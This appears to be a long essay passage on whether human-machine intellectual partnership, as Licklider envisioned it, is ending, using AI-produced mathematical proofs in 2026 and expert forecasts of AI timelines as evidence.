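The conjecture concerns puzzles in which every rule links two variables, so that the value of one determines the value of the other. A solution that satisfies all the rules is easy to find if one exists. Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which some solution satisfies almost all the rules from puzzles in which no solution satisfies more than a tiny fraction. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The conjecture implies that for many practical optimization problems, it is also NP-hard to do even slightly better than the standard approximations.

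Khot posed the Unique Games question, and OpenAI decided to attempt it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a report that most of the results in the release came from a single prompt. If the Unique Games proof was one of them, people contributed nothing to the thinking beyond posing the problem.

The central idea does not seem to come from earlier human work either. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist married to Aaronson, had worked towards a proof for years. She started reading the paper that night. She told him that it rested on a completely new and bizarre code, built up recursively, which she called "some alien craziness". The paper was so badly written that she needed one of OpenAI's own models to collect claims scattered through it. She still thought there might be a more natural proof.

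People were still working on the problem. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), three computer scientists heard rumours of an AI proof and rushed to publish a milestone of their own. Their result fell short of a proof, and it is impossible to say how much longer they would have needed to find one.

Lean confirmed the Unique Games proof, but a day after the release hardly anyone understood any of the 372 results. By late October, mathematicians had a shared repository for correcting and annotating OpenAI's write-ups. Torres (2026) lists the repository in *Simons Foundation AI math initiative, authorship disclosure norms, EditorCheck peer review audit*.

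Moshkovitz had always believed the conjecture, but Aaronson describes another result from the same release that was the opposite of what most experts expected. In 2007 he and Greg Kuperberg had asked whether a quantum computer could carry out any quantum operation efficiently if it could consult the right table of stored answers. OpenAI's proof shows that it could.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

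On 26 October OpenAI announced that its AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of true or false for *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three of them. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ steps. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured in 1999 that better algorithms can reduce the exponent only by a constant factor, so every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c greater than zero.

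OpenAI's algorithm needs about 2^(n · log log n / √log n) steps, leaving out a constant in the exponent. As *n* grows, the fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero, so it eventually falls below any fixed c, but it shrinks very slowly. With a billion variables and base-2 logarithms, it is still about 0.9. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm tries every combination unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could hold. The result is therefore no use for solving real 3-SAT problems. It matters because researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard, and those arguments have now lost their support.

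A day after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic published its own refutation in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The company credits the discovery to an internal Claude model and also has a proof in Lean. One day would have been very little time for Claude to find, write up and formalize a proof in response to OpenAI's result, though it is possible in principle. If the two companies' models reached the same result separately, a particular person's insight was probably not decisive at either company.

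It happened again on 23 November, when both companies released proofs of the conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The companies proved different lower bounds (Aaronson 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*), which suggests that their arguments were not identical.

Anthropic's paper lists 92 references, so Claude was building on a great deal of earlier research, most of it by people. But a human mathematician would build on the same research and still get the credit for a new idea.

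People did much of the explaining. The website that hosts Anthropic's paper labels it as mainly AI-generated, with human understanding of "some parts". Within days of the announcements, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each written a simpler proof with a somewhat slower algorithm, and Fortnow advised readers to start with O'Donnell's. OpenAI arranged for Impagliazzo and Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, and Ryan Williams to verify and study its proof that the hypothesis is false.

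### The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture

Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made their conjecture in 2009, and a startup called Physical Superintelligence announced a proof in early November 2026. The conjecture is about polynomials that take yes-or-no inputs and have values between 0 and 1. They conjectured that at least one input must noticeably influence the polynomial's value unless the polynomial is nearly constant. The minimum influence may shrink as the polynomial's degree *d* rises, but only at a moderate rate. In the new proof, this minimum is roughly 1/d⁶.

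Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* why the conjecture matters for quantum computing. If a quantum algorithm reads its input *T* times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial of this kind, with degree at most 2*T*. An ordinary computer can read the most influential input, put its value into the polynomial, and repeat until no remaining input has much influence. By then the polynomial is nearly constant, so the computer can output the likely answer. A quantum computer therefore can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary computer.

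David Turturean and Jim Halverson led the work. The company obtained the proof by running its own research system on an unreleased Claude model. Aaronson does not know how much the system added to the model. This matters for dividing credit between the two companies but makes little difference to Licklider's question, because both the system and the model are machines.

The proof has a Lean certificate, and people understood it sooner than they understood most of the October results. Four researchers at MIT and Stanford had written an exposition by the time Aaronson discussed the proof. He thinks people would very likely have found a proof given some more years. If he is right, AI found this one sooner than people would have, but the result was not beyond human ability.

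### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about how evenly the primes are spread. Near a large number x, about one number in every ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these chances gives an estimate of about 78,627 primes below a million, which is 129 more than the true number, 78,498. Roughly, the hypothesis is that the error for numbers up to *n* never grows much faster than √n, which is 1,000 when *n* is a million.

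Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof on 20 November. Unlike most of OpenAI's October results, the proof came from a long collaboration. Alpöge had planned since his student days to work on the problem. He thought of combining two approaches that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided the search for a similar setting where they might prove the real hypothesis.

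Then Claude took the lead. The argument derives from an older proof of an analogous hypothesis about a different kind of number system. That proof involves counting how many times certain zeros are repeated, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude found that an operation called a theta lift could imitate one repetition. Claude then suggested chaining about √X theta lifts for a calculation that runs up to X, an idea Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. He writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he had little mastery of some of the mathematics involved. The timeline Claude compiled for him begins on 6 October.

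This is a case of symbiosis, because Claude built on Alpöge's ideas and its results changed what he tried next. But Licklider expected people to make the leading contributions, and here Claude took the lead partway through the project. Nobody has reported whether Claude could have found the proof without Alpöge. The only detailed account is his, and he works for the company that makes Claude, although he credits himself with a substantial share of the early ideas.

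The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. Alpöge also generated a version in ordinary mathematical prose, but it was more than 250,000 pages long, and he decided not to publish it. Torres reports that outside researchers compiled the code, and that the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the next day that it proves the Riemann hypothesis as stated in the library. Several independently written checkers also accepted the proof.

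Nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain the whole argument. He released it before mastering much of the surrounding mathematics, and he expects others to simplify it quickly. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, thinks people will need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves. Simpler proofs about 3-SAT took only days, but the original argument there was far shorter and stayed mostly within one field.

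A person working without AI may have come close to the same result. A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil released a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo in *Hurried Announcement* (2026). Brian Conrad of Stanford had been studying the draft for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found in it with the help of AI models. Unless Masullo can repair the draft, it doesn't count as a human proof. AI models helped check a person's work in this case, whereas Licklider had expected people to judge the computer's contributions.

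| | Unique Games | Exponential Time | Aaronson-Ambainis | Riemann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posed the problem | Khot, 2002 | Impagliazzo and Paturi, 1999 | Aaronson and Ambainis, 2009 | Riemann, 1859 |
| Chose to attempt it | OpenAI | OpenAI and Anthropic | Physical Superintelligence | Alpöge |
| Found the central idea | AI | AI | AI | Alpöge and Claude, with Claude leading later |
| Wrote the proof | AI | AI | AI | Mostly Claude |
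| Checked it | Lean | Lean | Lean and human experts | Lean and independent checkers |
| Explained it | People, with AI's help; barely begun in October | People, within days | People, by the announcement | Nobody yet |

A Lean check can confirm that a theorem is true even when the written proof is wrong, and only someone who understands both versions will notice. Torres describes an October paper on OpenAI's result about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The paper reported that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one.

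### Closer partnerships

In September 2025 Aaronson was working with AI in a way that Licklider would have recognised. Willison (2025) quotes his account of asking GPT-5 for help with a proof about quantum computing. It gave him a wrong answer, he explained the error, and after a few more rounds it gave him something better. He compared this to working with a graduate student or colleague. He thought AI could help an expert who was stuck, but almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper correctly.

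Thirteen months later, AI systems were settling major problems in the same field from a single prompt. For some questions, the period when an expert and a machine did best by reasoning together may have lasted little more than a year.

In other partnerships in 2026, two groups of researchers heard the same open question in cryptography at an institute in Berkeley and worked on it separately with the same OpenAI model. They posted their papers on the same day, and both credited the model with the core ideas, according to Scientific American. The researchers had recognised a good question and set up their own workflows, but those workflows seem to have mattered less than the model they shared.

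People were also involved throughout OpenAI's work on the Navier-Stokes equations, but more as supervisors than as partners, because nobody can follow the reasoning of 10,000 AI agents step by step. The journalist Konstantin Kakaes reports in *Transformation* that the agents, working autonomously but directed by the company's mathematicians, found a case in which the equations break down. This resolved one of the six Millennium Prize problems still open. The result built on a long research programme and started a dispute over credit.

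People have also improved on results that AI found first. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. Quanta Magazine calls this the first historically significant proof by an AI model, and reports that mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks. One of them, Will Sawin of Princeton, published his improvement alone. This was a joint advance, although the mathematicians built on the model's result instead of working with the model.

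### When the experiment sets the pace

Testing a hypothesis in biology, unlike checking a mathematical proof on a computer, can mean waiting for cells to grow. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes two machines that did laboratory research long before today's language models. Adam studied the functions of yeast genes. It stored competing hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory robots, and updated the probability it gave each hypothesis. Eve later used a similar cycle to search for drugs.

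King calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge on its own in this way. He led the project, so he is hardly a neutral judge, but Adam did perform the specific cycle of work he describes. People had chosen the organism, supplied the background knowledge and built the laboratory. Adam formed and tested hypotheses, work that Licklider had divided between people and computers, but only within a small area that people had defined.

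Adam also shows why faster thinking has a limited effect in such a field. It could start more than a thousand experiments a day, but each could take up to five days, because a computer can't make yeast grow faster. If experiments take half of a project's time, a machine that did everything else instantly would only double the project's speed. Running more experiments at once helps only when they don't depend on each other's results.

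King thinks people still have better practical laboratory knowledge than machines, are more flexible, and are better at telling important questions from merely manageable ones. He also distinguishes predicting from doing science. AlphaFold 2, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well, and its database covers more than 200 million. But people defined the problem, chose the data and decided what would count as success. By that standard, AlphaFold was an outstanding tool in a joint advance.

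Scientists now use AI even to help choose their research questions. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT. The scientists often asked it to propose what to investigate when they were exploring possible directions, but when developing a particular question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked it to improve or evaluate that idea. They followed up on about a third of their requests for help carrying out research, and more often when the work needed more expertise.

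All three researchers have ties to OpenAI, and the scientists, who had enrolled in a special plan, may be unusually enthusiastic. It is also impossible to tell from the messages which suggestions led to discoveries. Still, these exchanges are much closer to the partnership Licklider described than a proof from a single prompt is. More than half of the average scientist's messages were about reading and writing, the sort of preparation that had filled Licklider's own days.

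### Understanding as the goal

Aaronson thinks mathematicians will be satisfied with the Riemann proof only when they can explain it themselves. In his view, the goal is understanding, which a proof checked only by programs does not provide. According to Torres's summary, a group of geometers took a similar position when they advised doctoral students in October 2026. They argued that researchers should keep the authority to decide which questions matter and should verify everything that AI produces.

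William Thurston, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, also put understanding first, in much the same terms, in 1994. No machine threatened to prove important theorems then, so the emphasis on understanding did not begin as a way to discount what machines had achieved. Lauren Williams of Harvard made a related point to The Washington Post (2026), describing it as a misconception that mathematicians merely pull conjectures from a box and try to prove them. Much of their work is deciding what to ask and inventing the concepts needed to ask it.

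A dispute over a student competition at Caltech shows this view in practice. The organisers planned to give 100 teams AI and 40 hours to work on open problems. About two thousand mathematicians signed a letter against the event, and about as many people applied to take part. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the two sides agreed that the teams would instead look for new proofs of old results whose existing proofs are long and hard to understand. Some teams would then spend two months revising and writing up their results with mentors.

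If understanding is the goal, a proof that nobody can explain is an unfinished advance. People will have to take part in finishing it because they are the ones who need to understand it, but they may not lead, just as a student takes part in a lesson without leading it. Moshkovitz needed a model to read the Unique Games paper, so AI is already helping with the explanations. The value of understanding is a good reason to keep doing mathematics, but weaker evidence that people are still making its main advances.

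### Credit and disclosure

Mathematicians also disagree about who should be credited as author of the proofs. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed and thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves authorship for people. Anthropic's paper on 3-SAT instead names the company as the author.

Some mathematicians refused to sign the declaration because they think an AI system that produces a valid proof can deserve authorship. In Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, Michael Harris defends the declaration's position as a political choice that does not follow from the meaning of the word "author". In May, Fortnow instead proposed on Computational Complexity (2026) that when a company uses an unreleased model, it should be the author, but once the public can use the model, it becomes a tool,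 and the researcher only has to disclose its role.

Under Fortnow's rule, the same model could find the same proof from the same prompt, and the authorship would depend on when the model was released. The rule may work well for journals, but it makes the names on a paper poor evidence of who did the thinking. Disclosures of AI use are better evidence. Abrishami, in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, found that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4 per cent in April 2026 to 25 per cent in August.

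The increase may reflect both more mathematicians using AI and more of those users admitting it. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals and conferences to require detailed statements, which would help to separate the two. In his own statement, he says that he used a model to find and check facts but wrote every word himself. That is a much smaller contribution than finding a proof, but both count equally in a simple tally of disclosures.

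Abrishami's figures for August make this distinction, and only 6 per cent of all preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution, about a quarter of those that mentioned AI. At least until the end of the summer, AI was mostly assisting with ordinary mathematics, and people were still having most of the ideas. The figures predate the October results, and the balance may have changed a good deal since.

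### A selected sample

The famous proofs are not typical of research, or even of AI's attempts at it. When OpenAI announced ten earlier results in the summer, its researcher Noam Brown said the company had tried other major problems without success (Zvi, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). No company has published a full list of its failures, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate. Aaronson also notes that several AI results without Lean certificates had to be withdrawn, though no result with a certificate had been withdrawn by 20 November.

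Famous problems suit machines in other ways. Each has a precise statement, decades of published work to draw on, and an answer that a program can check. Most importantly, somebody had already posed them. A list of solved conjectures can't include a theory that nobody had thought to ask for, so it leaves out the formulative thinking that Licklider considered a large part of intellectual work.

Even so, the proofs count against Licklider's forecast that people and computers would make the main advances together. One sign that the interim has ended is that machines make such advances without human help once the problem is posed. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the proofs of the Unique Games and Aaronson-Ambainis conjectures probably meet that standard, though a model credited with a discovery may still have had hints from people along the way. The Riemann proof, the most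 famous of these results, does not meet it.

It is harder to tell whether a person still improves on what the machine could do alone. Alpöge's work with Claude is the obvious case to test, but that would require running the same model on the same problem without him, and without the finished proof in its training data. Among the functions Licklider reserved for people, machines have taken over much of forming hypotheses and, through proof checkers, judging proofs. People still chose nearly all the problems, and OpenAI released its October results on the advice of a group of distinguished mathematicians.

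For well-posed problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, the interim was therefore ending in autumn 2026, and for some it had probably ended already. It continued in the laboratory sciences, partly because machines still depended on people to decide which ideas were worth a week of experiments.

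## Arguments and forecasts about how long the interim will last

If the interim is ending for well-posed problems in mathematics, it could end soon in other kinds of work or last for decades there. The best-known argument that the interim will be short comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who reasoned from the example of chess.

### The argument from chess

In February 2026 Amodei told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that software engineering was already in its "centaur phase" and that "the period may be very brief". He recalls in the transcript (Sozai's *Anthropic’s CEO*) that for 15 or 20 years after Deep Blue's victory, a person checking a chess engine's output could beat any person or engine alone. He expects software to go through similar stages, with AI first doing part of an engineer's work, then doing all of it while the engineer supervises, and finally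 working without the engineer. Axios' *AI's "centaur phase" consumes Silicon Valley* interprets "very brief" as perhaps only a few years.

Amodei did not set the argument out formally, but it seems to need five premises.

1. For a time, a person with a chess engine was better than either alone.
2. That time ended because engines improved until people had nothing to add.
3. Software engineers and AI are now at a similar stage.
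4. AI will improve at software until engineers have nothing to add.
5. AI is improving at software much faster than engines improved at chess, so this stage will be shorter.

The chess record broadly supports the first two premises, although the centaurs' lead was smaller than Amodei's summary suggests. The third is plausible but untested, because companies rarely measure how well AI does the same work without an engineer.

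Some evidence supports the fifth. Margondai and colleagues find that where AI has overtaken human experts, it has repeatedly gone from well below their level to at or above it in one to two years. In chess this took about 12 years, from 1985 to 1997, and the partnership between humans and computers then lasted another 15 to 25. If partnerships elsewhere lasted the same multiple of the overtaking time, they would last between one and four years. A ratio from a single game is weak evidence, but it shows how a partnership that lasted 15 or 20 years in chess could last only a few years in software.

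The fourth premise is the hardest to defend. The rules of chess define winning, but an engineer's customers often don't know what they want until they have seen a version they dislike. Margondai and colleagues list other areas where people kept an advantage, including long projects, unfamiliar problems and knowing when they are wrong. In one set of AI research tasks, the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32 hours. Those results are from an earlier generation of AI. Agents now complete some research tasks that would take a person days, so the human advantages may only delay the end of the partnership.

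Amodei himself said that chess and Go have an extremely high "intelligence ceiling", whereas the real world "has a lot of limiters". In biology, for example, someone has to run experiments and get medicines past regulators.

These limiters don't necessarily help the human partner. A five-year clinical trial takes just as long whether or not a person helped design the drug. A limiter keeps people in the partnership only if they are the ones who must deal with it. But a low ceiling could help them by keeping the machine from getting far ahead. In the simulated chess teams, a weaker partner could still improve the result when the gap in strength was moderate.

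### The argument from bottlenecks

The case for a long interim starts from the work AI cannot do. Suppose every product requires two tasks, A, which AI can do, and B, which only people can do. If neither can replace the other, output = min(A, B), so the scarcer one limits output. Economists call this a Leontief production function.

For example, a software team might have 40 working hours a week. Each new feature takes one hour of programming (A) and one hour of finding out what customers need (B), so the team can finish 20 features a week. If AI takes over the programming and can program 10,000 features a week, the team can spend all its time on B, and weekly output is min(10,000, 40) = 40 features. A better programming system would then add nothing, whereas one more full-time person would add 40 features a week.

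The table shows what happens as AI takes over B as well, assuming that it can always do its own share fast enough.

| Work done by AI | Human hours per feature | Features a week |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 20 |
| All of A | 1 | 40 |
| All of A and half of B | 0.5 | 80 |
| All of A and 90% of B | 0.1 | 400 |
| All of A and 99% of B | 0.01 | 4,000 |
| Everything | 0 | No human limit |

People remain essential in every row except the last. Even when AI does 99 per cent of B, the team produces nothing if its human members stop work. But one small further advance makes them unnecessary. Today's need for people is therefore poor evidence that the need will last long.

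The model also implies that companies will try harder to automate B as they automate A. When people do both tasks, halving the time for B cuts the total from two hours to one and a half and raises output by a third. Once AI does all of A, halving the time for B doubles output. For example, a delay that nobody minded when programming took weeks becomes the slowest part of the job once AI does the programming.

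The assumption that neither task can replace the other is too strict for much real work. If programming is almost free, a company can build ten versions of a feature and see which one customers use, instead of spending an hour asking them. The extra programming replaces the conversation with customers, so people are less essential than the model implies.

How quickly B will shrink is an empirical question. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues collected more than 60,000 evaluations for *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), in which experienced workers judged how well AI did text-based tasks from their occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, AI succeeded roughly 60 per cent of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70 per cent by the third quarter of 2025. The improvement was gradual and spread across many kinds of work. If it continues, AI will complete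 most such tasks 88 to 97 per cent of the time by 2030.

That still leaves people something to do, partly because the standard was only "minimally sufficient quality". If a project needs ten such tasks and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is between 28 and 74 per cent, so somebody has to find the failures. People could still be needed well after AI can do nearly every part of the work, unless AI also becomes good at checking itself.

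### Being essential without contributing to the idea

The bottleneck argument is about output, but Licklider's forecast was about intellectual advances. A person can be essential to output without contributing to an advance. For example, a new drug needs an official to approve the clinical trial and a technician to keep the cells alive, but neither has to contribute to the idea behind the drug.

Douthat raised a similar case with Amodei. He said that AI has been better than radiologists at reading some scans for a while, yet hospitals still employ radiologists. Amodei thought that patients might value having a person involved for its own sake. If so, the radiologist is essential to the service but may add nothing to the diagnosis.

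People can also contribute to a discovery without being essential to it. A mathematician's suggestion might save an AI system a month of searching, even if the system would have made the discovery anyway. People could therefore stay essential in the economy long after the interim ended, or keep contributing good ideas after they stopped being essential. The bottleneck model supports a long interim only if part of B is thinking, such as working out which question to ask.

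### How far the length is a choice

Both arguments take the direction of AI research for granted. In *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026), the Stanford economist Gabriel Unger and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argue that researchers could change it. They think economic incentives and the culture of computer science have directed too much research towards automation, though they do not oppose all of it.

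Among other things, Unger and Narayanan propose "white-box agents", which would show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties as they worked, so that a person could step in partway. They imagine a world without open-source software, in which developers had to train coding agents to produce finished programs directly instead of readable code. Engineers could then only accept or reject the result, and Unger and Narayanan think the agents would replace engineers instead of amplifying their abilities. Real coding agents turned out differently, partly because public code repositories record the steps people take to build software. Law, medicine and many sciences have no comparable public records.

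They also want agents that respond quickly. They point out that if a colleague left the room for 20 minutes after every question, you would be delegating at best, not having a conversation.

This is very close to Licklider's call for tight coupling in 1960. He too wanted people to see intermediate results in time to change course. People waited then because computer time was scarce, but today they often wait because the agent is doing more of the work. Time-sharing removed the earlier delay without making the answers worse. Making an agent reply in seconds may mean giving it less time to think, which could lower the quality of its answers.

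Licklider also had no serious alternative to partnership, because the machines of his day could not do the work alone. Designers now have to choose between automation and collaboration. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2026) argues that an AI tool cannot do both for the same task at once, and that tools which fail at automation also make bad collaborators, because they interfere with the expertise they were meant to replace.

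White-box agents might even shorten the interim. To build them, researchers need records of how lawyers or doctors get from a question to an answer, and the same records could train an agent to do the whole job. Unger and Narayanan acknowledge that companies are already collecting such records in order to automate work.

The main objection to their programme is that competition favours whatever works best. Suppose one company has a person respond to its AI at every step, while a rival lets the same AI work alone. Once the results are equally good, the first company pays more and waits longer for no benefit. Tim O'Reilly, the head of a technology publisher, accepts much of this in *Human-Pilled* (2026), an essay defending human expertise. He agrees with the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods backed by enormous computing power eventually beat methods built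 on human knowledge.

O'Reilly thinks people still give AI its focus. When a manager at his company asked to hire another person, an agent examined the department's work and recommended the hire. A colleague then told it to consult the company's library of expert books. The agent then concluded that another hire would make things worse, and that the department should first find out why it had so much repetitive work. The colleague's contribution was valuable, but it was a single instruction that a company could easily build into the agent.

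Competition does not always favour automation, however. Unger and Narayanan report that a small but growing number of businesses have turned to collaboration after automation disappointed them. In experiments, pairs of people and AI have mostly done worse than the stronger partner alone, but better design could improve their results and lengthen the interim by making people more useful. Once AI does better alone, better design is unlikely to be enough to keep people in the work. That would require customers who insist on human involvement, laws that mandate it, or an agreement among companies to slow down.

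### Forecasts of when machines will lead

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the largest published survey of AI researchers. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The combined answers gave a 10 per cent chance that by 2027 "unaided machines" would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and a 50 per cent chance that they would by 2047.

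A newer survey, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), covered AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events, in April and May 2026. The milestone was commercially available AI that outperforms all but the top tenth of professionals on at least 90 per cent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050.

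When the condition is taken into account, multiplying the two medians gives only about a 40 per cent chance of such AI by 2050. The chance reaches 50 per cent in about 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions.

Other groups expect machines to lead much sooner. The national security professionals surveyed in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the future of national security* gave a median best guess of 2032 for artificial general intelligence (AGI). AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that entrants in an earlier forecasting exercise gave a median of 2030 for AI better than people at every cognitive task. The forecasters chose to take part, so they probably follow AI more closely than most researchers and may already have been more impressed by it.

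| Who answered | Milestone | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Every task | 2047 | 10% chance by 2027 |
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Every occupation | 2116 | 10% chance by 2037 |
| AI experts, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Nearly all non-physical professional work | 2050, if before 2100 | 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 |
| Superforecasters, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | The same | 2047, if before 2100 | Not given here |
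| Security professionals (Institute for Security and Technology) | AGI | 2032 | 90% confidence by 2040 |
| Forecasting entrants (AI Futures Project) | Every cognitive task | 2030 | Not given here |

The first two rows show how much wording matters. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly so. Yet the researchers put the second milestone 69 years after the first. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Before answering about all occupations, respondents had to think about particular ones, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have reminded them of difficulties.

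Another change of wording halved the forecast wait for machines that could do every task. When researchers were asked for the probability that this would happen by certain years, their answers implied an even chance after 34 years, but when they were asked for the year in which the probability would reach certain levels, the answers implied 17. Many people apparently have no settled forecast to report. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends replacing the single median with a range, and summarises the experts' view of full automation as most likely between 2048 and 2103.

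None of these milestones exactly marks the end of Licklider's interim. Tasks such as wiring a house require hands, but Licklider was forecasting who would lead in thinking. More importantly, the questions compare machines with people, while the test for synergy compares machines alone with people using machines. In chess, machines overtook people in 1997 but did not overtake people using machines until many years later.

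Another question in the 2023 survey gives some idea of how long the second stage might last in general. The median researcher gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than people in all professions within two years of being able to do every task better than people can, and a 60 per cent chance within 30 years. If people can still contribute while the gap is moderate, these answers are consistent with a partnership lasting decades after machines take the lead.

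### Why the newest forecasts are earlier

Forecasters have recently tended to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts did so less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI to solve 33 per cent of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030, and that a model reached that level soon after the survey closed.

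Some forecasts in the 2023 survey also look too slow. Respondents expected AI to take more than ten years to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Within about three years, AI had helped to settle two of these, the Navier-Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis. Errors about mathematics or programming don't prove that the respondents' forecasts for all human work are too slow, but they are a reason to give the later dates less weight.

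The biggest revision came in November 2026 from a group known for a scenario in which AI rapidly automates its own development. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

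In August, the most bullish member of the group had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50 per cent. METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic changed their minds most. They took it to mean that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in their most aggressive earlier forecast, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4 per cent.

They then extended several recent trends. Most of the results fell between February 2027 and the middle of 2028. Several of the methods rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own figures, so an error there would affect all of those methods, which makes the agreement less reassuring. The group published quickly and has not worked out why its earlier model was wrong. It also wants AI companies to pause, though that does not make its calculations wrong.

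Even if the date is right, a superhuman AI researcher would not by itself end the interim in AI research. The definition compares AI alone with people who have no AI, so meeting it would correspond to Deep Blue's victory, not to the later point when centaurs lost their advantage over computers alone. People working with such a system might still do better than the system alone, at least for a while.

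The speed of later progress is also in dispute. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked forecasters whether AI might soon make six years' worth of progress in two, which would be three times the old pace. AI forecasting experts gave this a 20 per cent chance and superforecasters 8 per cent. Anthropic's estimated pace is already twice the old one, but this is one company's figure over a short period. Ambiguous goals could slow automated research, as could the long wait to learn whether a new algorithm improved a model.

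Licklider's range of "10 or 500" years was wide, and today's is not much narrower in proportion. Counted from late 2022, an interim ending in 2027 would last four or five years, and one ending in 2116 about 93. The longer is around 20 times the shorter, compared with 50 times for Licklider's figures. The biggest change is that both ends of the range are lower. The earliest forecasts fall below his ten years, and even the latest median is far below 500. Counted from 1965, the same two end dates give interims of 62 and 151 years.

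### Setting goals after machines lead

Licklider did not say who would set the goals after the early years. Machines would not automatically take over this role just because they thought better than people. A client decides what sort of house to build, even though the architect knows much more about houses, because the client has to live in it. People could keep setting goals for machines for the same reason, as long as they retained the authority to do so.

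But goals are rarely complete when someone first states them. A request to cure a disease leaves open how much risk patients should bear and how much to spend. The machine has to ask a person to make these choices or make them itself. The more of them it makes, the less the original goal determines the result. O'Reilly writes that only a human sets an AI model in motion, but he concedes that this is changing a little as agents take on longer tasks.

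People would also need to know whether the machine had done what they wanted. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that today's agents give their human overseers hardly any way to check them, and that long use of automation weakens the skills needed for checking. They report no new experiment, and they think better tools and working practices could help. If they are right about the present trend, people could keep announcing goals while losing the ability to tell whether machines were pursuing them.

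Whether goal-setting would still count as symbiosis depends on what "symbiosis" means. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) expect AGI to arrive as societies of agents that people will have to learn to direct, govern and live among. They compare this with earlier evolutionary transitions, such as the one from single-celled to multicellular organisms. In that broad sense, symbiosis could continue even if no person could follow the machines' reasoning.

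Licklider's sense was narrower, because it required both partners to contribute to the same line of thought. Someone who states a goal once and later receives the result is closer to a customer than a partner. But if the machine's findings change that person's goal, and the new goal changes what the machine does next, they are still thinking together about what is worth doing. Even so, the interim as Licklider defined it would be over if machines made the main intellectual advances.
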